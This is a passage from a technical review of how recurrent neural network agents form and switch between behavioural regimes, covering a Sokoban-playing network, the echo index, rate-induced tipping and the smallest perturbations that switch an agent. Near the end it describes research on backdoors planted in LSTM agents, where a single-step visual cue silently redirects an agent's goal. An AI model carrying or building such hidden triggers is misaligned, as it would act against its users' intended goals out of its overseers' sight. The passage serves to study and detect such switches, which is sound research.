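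Halloran and colleagues also prove that small differences cannot grow exponentially inside a Mamba layer. The divergence behind the untrained Mamba agents' positive Lyapunov indicator therefore probably comes from the game, because once two agents press different buttons, they see different screens. This result also means that a ghost orbit is much less likely in a Mamba network than in a GRU, which can respond to the same sequence in several ways.

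### A Sokoban player with time to think

In the mazes, repetition keeps the input nearly periodic. A test of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban came closer to the frozen-input experiment. The player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the network for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. It has three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times per move. Its hidden state has 19,200 dimensions, with 64 numbers per layer for each of 100 squares.

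At the start of a level, the network receives the same observation several times, and its actions are not carried out. During these repetitions, called thinking steps, the network runs as an autonomous system.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the hidden state to predict which direction each box will later move. The plan predicted by the probes became longer and more accurate over the first thinking steps. Adding six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. The network solved 6.9% of the levels only with the extra steps and 2.2% only without them. The success rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

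The hidden state is therefore still changing when the agent normally makes its first move. In some levels it keeps changing for much longer. The agent solves one level with up to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more, and it solves another only with 128, the largest number tried. In the second level, the hidden state must still have been changing after 64 steps, because another 64 changed the outcome. It could be in a slow transient or a lasting oscillation, since success rates are consistent with both. Distinguishing them would require longer frozen-input runs from several hidden states.

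### Two routes for one box

In the simplest level on which Taufeeque and colleagues tested the same network, the agent has two equally good paths. Without intervention, it takes three steps to the right, then turns round and goes left. When they edited the hidden state at the first step to favour the right-hand path, the agent took that path without turning back, and the opposite edit sent it left. When they edited the state to impose a detour in an almost empty level, the agent followed the detour for the four steps that the edits lasted, then switched to a shorter path. So the hidden state can hold either of two equally good plans, but it does not keep every plan imposed on it.

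*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the network selects a route. Certain channels of the hidden state mark the squares from which a box will go up, down, left or right. Channels for the same direction excite each other, and those for different directions inhibit each other at the same square. The two-neuron robot controller's wiring is thus repeated at every square. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were active at first, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained active.

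The starting hidden state can determine which route the network chooses. In a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with most of both routes already marked in its hidden state. When two squares were missing from each route, the network chose the longer one. When a third square was missing from the longer route, it chose the shorter one, although the observation was the same.

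We would expect this from a bistable network, but it does not prove that both plans would last forever if the observation were held fixed. They can determine the agent's behaviour without lasting that long. Once the agent has pushed the box in one direction, the observation favours the plan it has begun, and it may be impossible to push the box back. A short-lived difference in the hidden state can therefore have a permanent effect by changing the warehouse.

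The competition between directions appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Before that, the connections were close to zero and had the opposite pattern. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar wiring in most of the four other networks they trained from different random weights.

They also changed the strength of the recurrent connections directly, which amounts to changing a bifurcation parameter. At the trained strength, a plan fades as it extends, so the network fails on levels much larger than those it trained on. With the connections 1.2 times as strong, plans last longer, and the agent solved a level of 40 × 40 squares. At 1.4 times, the plan for the same level got stuck in a loop and could not be revised, while activity elsewhere changed erratically from step to step. (According to the main text, the agent solved the large level at 1.4 times, but the appendix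 describes this failure.) The network's long-run behaviour changes qualitatively somewhere between the trained strength and 1.4 times that strength, but nobody has located the point or identified the type of bifurcation.

### Walking in circles

The Sokoban agent also walks in loops, most of which are not limit cycles. In the first few moves of a level, it often returns to an earlier position without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels. The agent's hidden state changes during these loops, even though the warehouse is the same before and after. On hard levels, the accuracy of the agent's plan, scored from 0 to 100, rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 at comparable steps outside them.

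Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in 60% of levels. The loops mostly give the agent time to plan and end when the plan is ready, so they are transients of the joint system. A plot of the agent's position alone would not distinguish them from the cycles of the maze agents.

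A few loops do last. When a level has become unsolvable, the agent goes round in circles until time runs out. In one solvable level, it puts a box on a target, removes it, puts a second box on the same target, and repeats the sequence indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues report that this is rare. It looks like a stable cycle of the closed loop, but unlike the cycles in the mazes, it is a failure. They do not report whether the agent could solve the same level from a different hidden state, which would be needed to show that a good and a bad regime coexist there.

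## Networks whose input keeps changing

The observation usually changes before the hidden state has settled, except in special cases such as the Sokoban network's thinking steps. We then can't count the agent's regimes by listing the attractors for each frozen observation. Instead, we can feed the network the same sequence of observations from many starting hidden states and count the different sequences of hidden states it ends up following.

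Suppose the input u of the example neuron, x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u), jumps at random between −0.5 and +0.5. A state at or below −0.802 remains at or below −0.802 whatever the inputs are, and each step shrinks the distance between two such states by at least 28% if they receive the same input. All trajectories that start in this range therefore converge to one fluctuating sequence. By symmetry, all trajectories that start at or above +0.802 converge to another. The neuron thus has two stable responses to the same input sequence, neither of which is a fixed point.

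### The echo index

Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, call the number of such stable responses the echo index. The name comes from the echo state property. A network has this property for a given input if only one sequence of states fits that input over the whole past and future. Ceni and colleagues argue that some tasks require several responses, although engineers have traditionally regarded a network without the property as unreliable. For example, a network that keeps a running sum modulo N has to respond to the same inputs in N different ways, depending on the number it started from.

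For the formal definition, write the update as x[k+1] = G(u[k+1], x[k]), where k runs over all integers, and fix the input sequence. An entire solution is a sequence of states that obeys this update at every past and future step. It is uniformly attracting if each state x[k] has a neighbourhood B[k] such that the update maps B[k] into B[k+1] and

supⱼ max{‖Φ(k, j, y) − x[j+k]‖ : y in B[j]} → 0 as k → ∞.

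Here Φ(k, j, y) is the state that the network reaches k steps after starting from y at time j. The supremum over j means that convergence must be equally fast for every starting time. The echo index is n if there are n uniformly attracting entire solutions that stay at least some fixed distance apart and whose neighbourhoods can cover all of the state space except an arbitrarily small part around the basin boundaries.

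The echo index is undefined if some starting states lead to a quasi-periodic or chaotic attractor, so it does not apply to many of the reward-trained decision networks. Like VAA, it counts the phases of a cycle separately, so the example neuron with a self-weight of −2 has an index of 2 at zero input.

### Why pullback attractors are not enough

The theory of systems whose rules change over time already included the pullback attractor, which consists of the states the network would approach at the present moment if it had started further and further in the past. *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses this concept to analyze all input sequences from a given range together. But a pullback attractor describes where the network's past has led it, and its future behavior may be different.

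Ceni and colleagues illustrate the problem with the system

x[k+1] = tanh(u[k]·x[k]/(1 + |x[k]|)),

where u is 1/1.5 before step 0 and 1.5 from then on. Before step 0, every state shrinks towards zero, so after an infinitely long past the state is exactly zero. The sequence that is always zero is the only entire solution, and the system has the echo state property. From step 0 on, however, zero is unstable. The slightest disturbance sends the state to about +0.41 or −0.41, and it stays there. The pullback attractor is a single state although the system has two possible futures. The echo index avoids this mistake because no entire solution here attracts its surroundings at all times, which leaves the index undefined.

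### Small inputs, large inputs and the range between

If the input varies only slightly around a constant value, the network keeps the stable regimes it has when the input is frozen at that value. Suppose the network has a fixed point at the constant input, and each update multiplies distances from it by at most M < 1 within a radius δ. If the variation in the input displaces the next state by at most γ, a state within δ of the fixed point is within Mδ + γ of it one step later. As long as this is less than δ, the state remains within δ of the fixed point, and in the long run it stays within γ/(1 − M). If the variation is small enough, each update also brings nearby states closer together, so trajectories that start near the fixed point converge to one another. Ceni and colleagues conclude that n such fixed points become at least n stable responses, and typically exactly n.

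Large inputs have the opposite effect because they push tanh neurons into the flat parts of their response, where differences between states almost disappear. In the example neuron, 2x lies between −2 and +2, so if |u| is always at least 3, the total input has a magnitude of at least 1. The slope of the update is then at most 0.84, so all states merge, even if u keeps changing sign. Ceni and colleagues prove that a network of such bounded units has an echo index of 1 if every neuron receives a large enough input. A large observation can still barely reach a neuron whose input weights are nearly perpendicular to it. The proof also does not cover ReLU units, whose slope remains 1 for any positive input.

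The same weights can therefore have different indices. Ceni and colleagues show this with x[k+1] = tanh(1.01x[k] + wu[k+1]), where u is random between −1 and +1 and w sets its strength. Without input, this neuron has stable states near ±0.17, and the folds lie at inputs of about ±0.0007. They ran ten starting states with the same random input at three strengths:

- At w = 0.0006, the input never reaches a fold, and the runs end in two separate responses.
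- At w = 0.01, all ten runs merge into one response, which switches irregularly between the neighbourhoods of the two former stable states.
- At w = 0.05, the runs again merge, and the single response wanders around zero.

At w = 0.01, all ten runs switch at the same moments, so the input history determines the state and the starting state has no lasting effect. A plot of just one run would instead look like a bistable agent that occasionally switches states.

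A finite recording cannot establish an echo index above 1, because the index is defined over the infinite past and future. Ceni and colleagues prove that changing only inputs arbitrarily far away in time can give any bounded input sequence an index of 1, because a long enough stretch of large inputs merges all responses. Showing that two responses last requires an argument that covers every input in a given range, like the one for the example neuron above.

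### Random switching between two inputs

Ceni and colleagues give such an argument for a network with two unconnected neurons. Its update is

x[k+1] = ¾x[k] + ¼tanh(Wx[k] + u[k+1]),

where the self-weights in W are 0.5 and 1.5. At each step, the input is either (0.25, 0.15) or (−0.25, −0.15), with equal probability. The first neuron has a self-weight below 1 and so has one stable state at any constant input. The second is bistable for inputs between about −0.21 and +0.21, a range that includes both of its possible inputs.

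If the second neuron's value is above 0.54, it stays above 0.54 under either input, and the distance between any two such states shrinks. The same holds below −0.54. The network therefore has two stable responses to every sequence of the two inputs, an upper one and a lower one. In a simulation with one random sequence, the network joined the upper response when it started at (0.1, −0.1) and the lower when it started at (0.1, −0.2).

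The boundary between the two basins moves at every step, and its position depends on future inputs. If the first input repeated forever, the second neuron would end up high from any state above about −0.32. If the second input repeated forever, it would end up high only from states above about +0.32. Between these values, the outcome depends on later inputs. In the simulated sequence, the boundary at step 0 was at about −0.1132. Two runs that started there 10⁻¹¹ apart stayed together for about 230 steps and then went to different responses. Near the boundary, a difference grows by at most 12.5% per step, so a difference of 10⁻¹¹ takes roughly 200 steps to become visible.

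### A trained network with two contexts

To test the idea on a larger network, Ceni and colleagues trained 500 tanh neurons on a context-dependent task. The network receives two continuously varying signals and has to copy one of them to its output. Two other inputs carry brief "on" and "off" pulses. After an "on" pulse, the network should copy the first signal until an "off" pulse switches it to the second. Each kind of pulse arrives about once every 100 steps, so the network has to store the latest one while both signals keep changing.

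The network has a second output for this memory, +1 for "on" and −1 for "off", which feeds back into the neurons. Training adjusted only the output weights, using 10,000 steps of data, and the network then performed the task well on another 5,000. The memory probably depends on the feedback, because the researchers had scaled the random recurrent weights so that their largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.9, which makes the zero state stable when there is no feedback or input.

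They then switched off the pulses, kept the two signals running, and started the network from 100 random states. Every run converged to one of two time-varying responses, one for each context. Each response looks erratic on its own, but it is stable, because runs from very different states converge to it. This is good evidence for an echo index of 2, although 100 starts could miss a response with a small basin of attraction.

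The result applies only to the input without pulses. If an "on" pulse sets the memory correctly from every state, all runs are in the same context after the first pulse. The input with pulses included would then have an index of 1. The network must have two stable responses between pulses, and each pulse must bring all runs to the same response, so the number of regimes depends on which observations we include.

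### How long each input lasts

*Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) shows that the index depends on how many times in a row each input occurs, as well as on the size of the inputs. The paper uses the two-neuron network above, with the second neuron's self-weight set to 1.75, and the inputs A = (0.25, 0.05) and B = (−0.25, −0.5). The second neuron is bistable when its input is between about −0.36 and +0.36. It therefore has two stable states under A, but only the lower one under B, which lies beyond the fold.

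A single B does not erase the memory, because the neuron moves at most a quarter of the way to its target at each step. If the second neuron starts from its upper stable state under A, at 0.93, it is still at 0.44 after 20 repetitions of B and climbs back if enough repetitions of A follow. On the 27th repetition of B, it crosses the basin boundary for A, at about −0.07, and no longer returns. About 30 repetitions are enough to take it across the boundary from anywhere in the upper half of the state space. Runs of B that long make trajectories from all starting states converge, whereas shorter runs can preserve both responses if there is enough time to recover between them.

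Ashwin and Ceni tested this with random sequences by running simulations from 50 starting states and counting the clusters of final states. With long sequences, the index was always 1 when runs of more than 30 Bs were allowed. With short runs of A, it could be 1 even when the longest runs of B were below 30, because several incomplete recoveries add up. After 100 steps, the states had not merged into one or two clusters. Even after 1,000 steps, some networks with an index of 1 appeared to have two responses because a long run of B had not yet occurred. A memory that lasts through a test may therefore still be erased by a rare sequence of observations.

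If each input lasts long enough, the frozen-input map again describes the network's behavior correctly. The attractor reached under one input lies in a basin of the next input's map, and that basin determines which attractor the network reaches next. Ashwin and Ceni prove that, in this case, the echo index is at least the number of distinct paths through the attractors. If one of the inputs has a single attractor that draws in every state, the index is exactly 1.

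When the input changes rapidly, the frozen-input map can fail completely. Ashwin and Ceni construct two maps, f₀(x) = f(x) + 1 and f₁(x) = f(x − 1). Alternating them cancels the shifts, so each pair of steps applies f twice. For example, if f(x) = tanh(2x), repeating f₀ leads every state to about 2, and repeating f₁ leads every state to about −1, so a frozen-input analysis finds one attractor for each. But alternating them preserves the two stable states of the example neuron, ±0.958. Ashwin and Ceni use a different f, for which each map also has one attractor but the alternation has infinitely many stable responses.

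### When the agent helps to produce its own input

The echo index assumes that every starting state receives the same input sequence. In closed loop, two starting states can soon lead to different actions and therefore to different inputs. Pasemann introduced the term *meta-transient* for the sequence of hidden states in an agent whose observations keep changing. At any moment, the hidden state is moving toward an attractor that the network would have if the current observation stayed fixed. The observation changes before the state gets there, and the state then moves toward a different attractor, or toward the same one in a new place.

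Pasemann argues that standard theories of driven systems do not fit this case because the observations, which combine the agent's movements with events in the world, neither follow a rule of their own nor come from a fixed list. The objection is strongest for physical robots, whose surroundings nobody can write down as equations. In a simulator, we can include the environment in the state, as Cyranka and colleagues did for the pendulum, and the joint system again has fixed rules if nothing in it is random.

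The concept of a meta-transient describes a network's behaviour but provides no way to count its regimes. Its main consequence is for memory, since an agent whose hidden state never reaches an attractor cannot store information by resting at one. Pasemann suggests that the memory of a situation corresponds to the basins of the attractors as they move and deform, and calls this a "blurred" memory. On this view, the agent's behaviour should stay much the same while the observations remain in a range where the number and type of attractors do not change.

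### Sweeps that produce a false loop

A hidden state that lags behind its input can look like one with two stable states. Consider a slow unit,

x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + 0.01u(t+1).

When u is held fixed, its only attractor is x = u. If u rises by r at every step, then after a few hundred steps x follows at a constant distance L below u. Substituting x = u − L into the update gives 0.01L = 0.99r, so L = 99r. When u falls at the same rate, x stays 99r above it. The upward and downward sweeps therefore trace two lines 198r apart, which looks like hysteresis.

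The gap shrinks in proportion to r, but the bistable example neuron's loop keeps a finite width. The table compares the two for sweeps between u = −1 and u = +1. The widths for the bistable neuron come from an approximation near the folds.

| Change in u per step | Gap for the slow unit | Loop width for the bistable neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.198 | about 1.12 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0198 | about 1.08 |
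| approaching 0 | 0 | 1.07 |

A sweep should therefore run in both directions and at several speeds, each perhaps a tenth of the one before. If the gap between the two directions also falls to a tenth, it is lag, but if it levels off, that is evidence of hysteresis. We can choose the speed from the slowest eigenvalue λ, because a unit like this one lags by rλ/(1 − λ). When λ is 0.99, keeping the gap below 0.01 requires r, the change in input per step, to be below about 0.00005, or 40,000 steps from −1 to +1. We can also check by stopping both sweeps at the same input in the middle of the loop and holding it there. The slow unit's two states then merge, while the bistable neuron's stay apart.

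A fast input can also hide real hysteresis. Pasemann notes that the jumps at the edges of the loop then disappear, leaving a "squashed" loop. In a network with internal noise, a very slow sweep gives the noise more time to push the state into the other basin before the input reaches the fold. The loop can therefore shrink as the sweep slows down, even though the noise-free network is bistable.

### Inputs that move too fast

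Pasemann's expectation that behaviour stays much the same while the attractors keep their number and type has an exception, which is rate-induced tipping: the state falls behind a moving attractor and ends up in another basin. The example neuron cannot tip in this way, but adding one slow unit s makes it possible:

s(t+1) = 0.9s(t) + 0.1u(t),  x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t) − s(t)).

When u is frozen at any value, s settles at u, so the neuron x receives zero net input and has its usual stable states at ±0.958. The eigenvalues at these states, 0.9 and 0.17, do not depend on u either. A frozen-input analysis therefore finds two attractors at every observation and no bifurcation.

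If u rises steadily by r per step, however, s lags behind and u − s approaches 10r. The neuron loses its lower state when this difference exceeds 0.533, so a long ramp causes a switch if r is above about 0.053. Suppose the agent is steering left at u = −1. If u rises to +1 over 40 steps, the difference stays below 0.5 and the agent keeps steering left. If u rises by the same amount over 20 steps, x crosses zero after 15 steps and the agent steers right from then on. An agent's observation changes twice as fast when it passes an object at twice the speed, so its speed could determine whether it keeps its mode.

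Ashwin and colleagues derive the critical rate for a simple continuous-time system, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, where the input λ rises at rate r and μ is a positive constant. With y = x + λ, the equation becomes dy/dt = y² − μ + r. When λ is held fixed, there is a stable state at y = −√μ and an unstable one at y = +√μ, and the distance between them does not depend on λ. While λ is rising, the state that follows the attractor is at −√(μ − r) and the threshold is at +√(μ − r). Increasing the input's speed, rather than its value, causes a fold at r = μ, where the two meet. At any faster rate, no state can track the moving attractor.

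Linearising the system gives a rough and less reliable estimate of the critical rate. It predicts a lag of r/(2√μ) and tipping when the lag equals the distance between the two frozen states, 2√μ, which gives a critical rate of 4μ. The true value is a quarter of this, because the pull towards the stable state weakens as the state falls behind. Ashwin and colleagues also show that an input that changes fast enough can push a system far from its stable state even when that state is the only one and is globally stable, so this can happen to monostable agents too.

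Recurrent networks usually run in discrete steps, and *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Kiers, 2019) works out the theory for that case. If a fixed point remains stable as the input moves from one constant value to another, a state that starts at that point will follow it to the end, provided the input changes slowly enough. In one example with two stable states, the input at step n is tanh(rn), which rises from −1 to +1. The state follows the fixed point at r = 0.2 but fails to follow it, or tips, at r = 0.5.

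Kiers also proves a condition one can check without trying different speeds. The network starts in its stable state for one observation, and the input is then held at a later observation on the same path. If the state settles at a different attractor from the one it should have followed, some way of speeding up the change will cause tipping. The two-unit network fails this check because its left-steering state at u = −1 moves to the right-steering one if u jumps to +1.

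Passing the check does not guarantee safety. In another of Kiers's examples, the state always lies in the correct basin, but a one-step pulse moves it from 0 to 6, past the unstable fixed point at 5 for the resting input, so it runs off to infinity. A region around the moving fixed point does guarantee safety if the state cannot leave the region, the region never shrinks as the input changes, and the region ends up inside the correct basin. For the example neuron, the states below −0.707 form such a region.

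It is hard to say in general how slowly the input must change to avoid tipping. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) points out that tipping can occur even when the input changes much more slowly than the network settles, if a small change in the input moves the stable state a long way. In the two-unit network, multiplying the difference u − s by 10 lowers the critical rate to about 0.005. The ramp from −1 to +1 must then take more than 375 steps, although the slow unit has a time constant of only about 10. The same paper mentions a class of nerve cells that fire when a voltage rises fast enough, regardless of its level, so sensitivity to speed can also be useful.

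There is little evidence on how often rate-induced tipping happens in trained networks. Ashwin and Ceni see an analogy between rate-induced tipping and the effect of short input runs on the echo index. *Position* (2026), a paper on models that learn a system's dynamics from data, reports no known attempt to capture rate-induced tipping with such a model. None of the studies of maze, pendulum and video-game agents tested ramping an observation at different speeds.

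Work on other systems suggests that a single critical rate may not be enough to describe a large network. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) examines the probability of tipping across many starting states and finds that slowing the change may prevent tipping only when the rate is practically zero. This is consistent with Kiers's theorem, which concerns a state that starts at the attractor rather than near the edge of its basin. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) shows that the boundary between rates that cause tipping and rates that do not can be fractal, even in a one-dimensional piecewise-linear map. Near such a boundary, a network that does not tip at two tested rates can still tip at a rate between them.

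## How small a perturbation can switch an agent

An agent with two regimes may switch between them after a single odd observation, or only after a large disturbance. Counting its attractors does not distinguish these cases. A better measure is the smallest switching input, which is the smallest disturbance that moves the agent to another regime and leaves it there after the disturbance ends. The agent must stay in the new regime because almost any agent behaves differently during a disturbance, and its hidden state may take many more steps to recover afterward.

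### Size, duration and timing

Suppose the example neuron, x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u), is resting at its upper state, 0.958. The input u drops from 0 to a constant negative value for a few steps, then returns to 0. The neuron switches if x is below 0, the basin boundary, when the pulse ends.

A one-step pulse u leaves the state at x = tanh(1.915 + u), so it switches the agent only if u is below about −1.92. A two-step pulse switches the agent if 2tanh(1.915 + u) + u < 0, which holds for u below about −1.21. Longer pulses can be weaker still, but a pulse of any length must be below the fold at −0.533.

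| Length of pulse in steps | Input must be below | Length × size | Length × size² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.92 | 1.92 | 3.67 |
| 2 | −1.21 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| 3 | −0.96 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| 5 | −0.76 | 3.79 | 2.87 |
| 10 | −0.62 | 6.15 | 3.79 |

Which of these pulses is smallest depends on how we measure size. The ten-step pulse has the lowest peak, the one-step pulse has the lowest total input, and the three-step pulse has the lowest sum of squares. Amplitude alone does not predict the outcome, since a pulse of −1 fails if it lasts two steps and succeeds if it lasts three. If the agent's sensor can only deliver values between −1 and +1, no pulse shorter than three steps can switch the agent.

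The timing of a pulse makes no difference while the neuron is at rest, but it does once the state is moving. If the input alternates between +0.3 and −0.3, the neuron's state and the basin boundary both move at every step. To switch the neuron, an extra one-step pulse must be below about −1.75 if it coincides with an input of −0.3, and below −2.06 if it coincides with +0.3. A pulse of −1.9 therefore switches the neuron at one step and fails at the next. If the agent chooses its actions at random, a perturbation of fixed size, duration and timing has only some probability of switching it.

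An experimenter can set the hidden state to any value, including values that no sequence of observations would produce. The smallest change to the hidden state that switches the agent can therefore be much smaller than any switching change the environment could cause through observations.

### Random kicks

One way to measure how easily a system switches is to disturb it at random many times. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, define basin stability as the share of a chosen region of states from which the system returns to the desired attractor. They estimate it by drawing T random starting states from the region, running the system from each, and counting how many return. If the true share is S, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/T), which is below 0.023 for 500 runs. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions,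 so a large network needs no more runs than a small one, although each run takes longer.

If every run returns, the formula gives a misleading error of zero, so it is better to calculate a bound directly. If the true chance of switching were p, all 300 runs would return with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.01. No switches in 300 runs therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the chance of switching. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a switch.

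The result also depends on the range the kicks are drawn from. If we draw one-step pulses for the example neuron evenly between −2 and +2, about 2% of them switch it. Between −4 and +4, 26% do, and between −1.9 and +1.9, none do. The percentage is informative only when reported with the range, which should match the disturbances the agent will meet. Menck and colleagues tried several regions for their main example and found no qualitative difference, but this is not guaranteed, as we can see from the neuron.

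They argue for basin stability because eigenvalues describe only small disturbances. In their simple model of the Amazon, forest grows only where tree cover exceeds a critical level. As the climate dries, that level rises, and the forest withstands smaller and smaller losses but recovers from slight ones as fast as ever, like the two-neuron decision network before its border collision. In networks of 100 chaotic oscillators, more random wiring improved the standard linear measure of how easily the oscillators synchronize but reduced the basin stability of the synchronized state.

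Li and colleagues also used random perturbations to the hidden states of their game agents. Most of the agents returned to their loops, which is evidence about the effect of typical perturbations of that size but provides little information about the worst one.

### Searching for the worst kick

Random kicks are an inefficient way to find the few directions in which a small kick would switch a large network. Suppose the basin boundary of a 250-neuron network is a flat surface at distance 1 from its resting state. A kick of length 1 straight towards the surface reaches it, but a kick of length 5 in a random direction crosses it only about 0.07% of the time, because usually little of the kick's length points towards the surface. If we tried 300 such random kicks, there would be about an 80% chance that none of them caused a switch.

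Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, therefore search for the worst case. A minimal fatal shock is the shortest vector from the desired state to the boundary of its basin. Their search has two stages:

1. Draw random shocks below some maximum size until one is fatal, lower the maximum to the size of that shock, and continue.
2. Starting from the smallest fatal shock found, keep its size fixed and turn its direction so that the system ends up as far from the desired state as possible after a set time. Then reduce the size slightly and repeat.

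The second stage works because trajectories that start near the boundary linger there, while those that start well beyond it soon move to another attractor. The distance after a set time therefore indicates how far a shock has pushed the state beyond the boundary.

Halekotte and Feudel applied the search to 59 plant-pollinator networks and a 120-node model of Britain's power grid. In the grid, the smallest shock they found slows seven northern nodes and speeds up others further away, which overloads the single line connecting those seven to the rest. The search gives the shock's direction as well as its size, and the direction shows where the network is weak. For a recurrent policy, the direction would show which neurons or pixels matter most for switching the agent.

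The smallest perturbation the search finds depends on the units of measurement. Halekotte and Feudel disturbed only the frequencies in the power grid because frequencies and phases have different units. In an agent, we could similarly restrict the search to observations its sensors can deliver. The search can stop at a local minimum, so it needs to be run from many starting points. Some basins in the power grid have fractal boundaries, so a slightly smaller shock in the same direction can be harmless while an even smaller one pushes the grid out of its basin. Halekotte and Feudel therefore stopped reducing the size of the shock only after several harmless results in a row.

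The search starts from a fatal shock because gradients help little far from a basin boundary. When the example neuron rests at its upper state, each step multiplies a small deviation by 0.166. Ten steps after the neuron responds to a slight change in its input, its state differs by only about 10⁻⁹ times that change. An optimiser that starts from a weak pulse therefore has almost no gradient to follow. Close to the boundary, small differences double at every step, so the gradient is large, but by then the search has nearly succeeded.

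We can find the switching threshold along a single direction without gradients. For the neuron, a one-step pulse of 0 does not cause a switch, while a pulse of −4 does. We repeatedly test the midpoint and keep the half of the interval that contains the threshold, which locates it to within 0.001 after twelve tests. This method assumes there is only one threshold along that direction, which fails for fractal basins.

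The size of any switching input we find is an upper bound on the size of the smallest one, because a better search might find a weaker one. A failed search gives no lower bound, which requires a proof that no input below a given size can switch the agent, like the proof that inputs above −0.533 cannot move the neuron out of its upper state.

*Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much random and optimised disturbances can differ in their effects on trained robots. The researchers tested policies that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They disturbed the policy for a while with an optimised patch in the image, then removed the patch and counted how often the unchanged policy still completed its task in the remaining time. As a control, they added random errors of the same size to the robot's actions.

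| When the disturbance ended | Optimised patch | Random errors, new direction each time | Random errors, one fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the patch first took effect | 77.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| Two seconds later | 36.2% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

These results are for the longer of two sets of tasks. Testing with random errors alone would have made it seem that the policy usually recovers. However, the policy has no recurrent memory, so the lasting damage is in the positions of the arm and the objects. The failures also do not prove that there is another attractor, because some robots might have succeeded with more time.

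To compare the conditions fairly, Wu and colleagues had to resume each run from exactly the same state. The simulator's standard save file left out several things, including the gripper's internal command, and that omission alone could change the first action after resuming. They accepted a saved state only if continuing from it reproduced the original run. A similar test of a recurrent agent would also have to save the hidden state.

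### A robot that reverses at a wall

Sándor, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Kick control*, built a LEGO robot in which an ordinary collision causes a switch. Each of its two driven wheels has a separate two-neuron controller that receives only the wheel's current angle. The neurons act on the wheel through simulated springs and rods, like the pistons of a steam locomotive. Because the neurons lag behind the wheel, they produce a torque in whichever direction it is already turning. Driving forward and backward are therefore coexisting limit cycles of the closed loop, provided the springs are stiff enough to overcome friction. Sándor and colleagues designed the controller from physical principles, without training.

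The robot has no distance or contact sensors, but it reverses when it drives into a wall. The wall holds back the wheels, which removes the forward limit cycle during contact, and the state moves towards the backward cycle. The forward cycle returns once the robot has pulled away, but by then the state is in the backward cycle's basin and stays there. The example neuron switches the same way when a pulse holds u beyond the fold for long enough. Sándor and colleagues found the reversal robust on rough surfaces but did not measure the weakest collision that causes it.

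Internal signals also switched the robot. Flipping the sign of the neurons' activations reversed the robot in every test, because it immediately reverses the torque. A second method flipped the sign of the measured wheel positions for a set number of control cycles, each lasting about 30 milliseconds. In 50 trials per duration, this was most reliable at three to five cycles, or roughly a quarter of a wheel turn. Longer signals worked less well, probably because a steadily turning wheel with a flipped position reading brakes in either direction, so a long signal also stops the reversal it has started. Unlike for the example neuron, a longer disturbance is not always a stronger one for this robot.

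### Planted switches in LSTM agents

Some experimenters have deliberately trained agents to change their behaviour after a brief cue. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) describes one such agent, which uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a gated recurrent network with a separate cell state for long-term storage. The agent crosses a grid with holes in it and sees only the cells around it. It normally heads for the top right corner, but if a certain pattern appears in its view for a single step, it heads for the top left corner for the rest of the episode.

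With the cue, the agent reached the alternative corner in 99.6% of trials on 27 × 27 grids with 27 holes, but in only 54.9% on 7 × 7 grids with seven holes. Yang and colleagues suggest that episodes on small grids may end before the cell state has settled after the cue.

The researchers then compared this agent's internal activity with that of an ordinary agent that saw the same cue. In both agents, some units reacted briefly and others hardly at all. Only the agent with the planted switch had units that stayed at a different level long after the cue. When they changed these units by hand, the agent switched destination in either direction but still avoided the holes. This is direct evidence that the hidden state carries the choice of destination.

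The grid agent's switch is not yet evidence of two attractors. Even the largest grid takes only a few dozen steps to cross, and a unit that lost 1% of its deviation per step would keep 67% of it after 40 steps. *BACKDOORL* (2021), which plants similar switches in agents for two-player games, states that an LSTM's memory of the cue gradually decays and lasts at most hundreds of steps. In that case the switch is a slow transient that outlasts the episode. Running the grid agent for thousands of steps with its observation frozen would show whether it has two attractors. Yang and colleagues always showed the cue at full strength, so the smallest input that switches the agent is unknown.

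The planted switch sometimes flipped without the cue. On an empty grid of 23 × 23 cells, the agent went to the alternative corner in all 1,000 trials, though these trials were identical and so amount to a single case. Between steps 23 and 30, a sequence of ordinary observations moved the same long-lasting units to their other level. In another layout, the agent saw the cue and switched, but later observations switched it back. Most such cases occurred in layouts unlike those in training. A search for single strange observations would miss them, because each observation was normal and only the sequence was unusual.

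### Agents without a planted switch

In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing for such switches in agents with ordinary training. They recorded agents playing simple video games, added noise to one past frame, and fed the altered recording through the network again. In a cart-pole game, the noisy frame could still change the preferred action 50 and 100 steps later. Shuffling the first few observations also changed later preferences, although the agent might normally see each of those frames. The effect appeared even in games where the current frame contains everything the agent needs.

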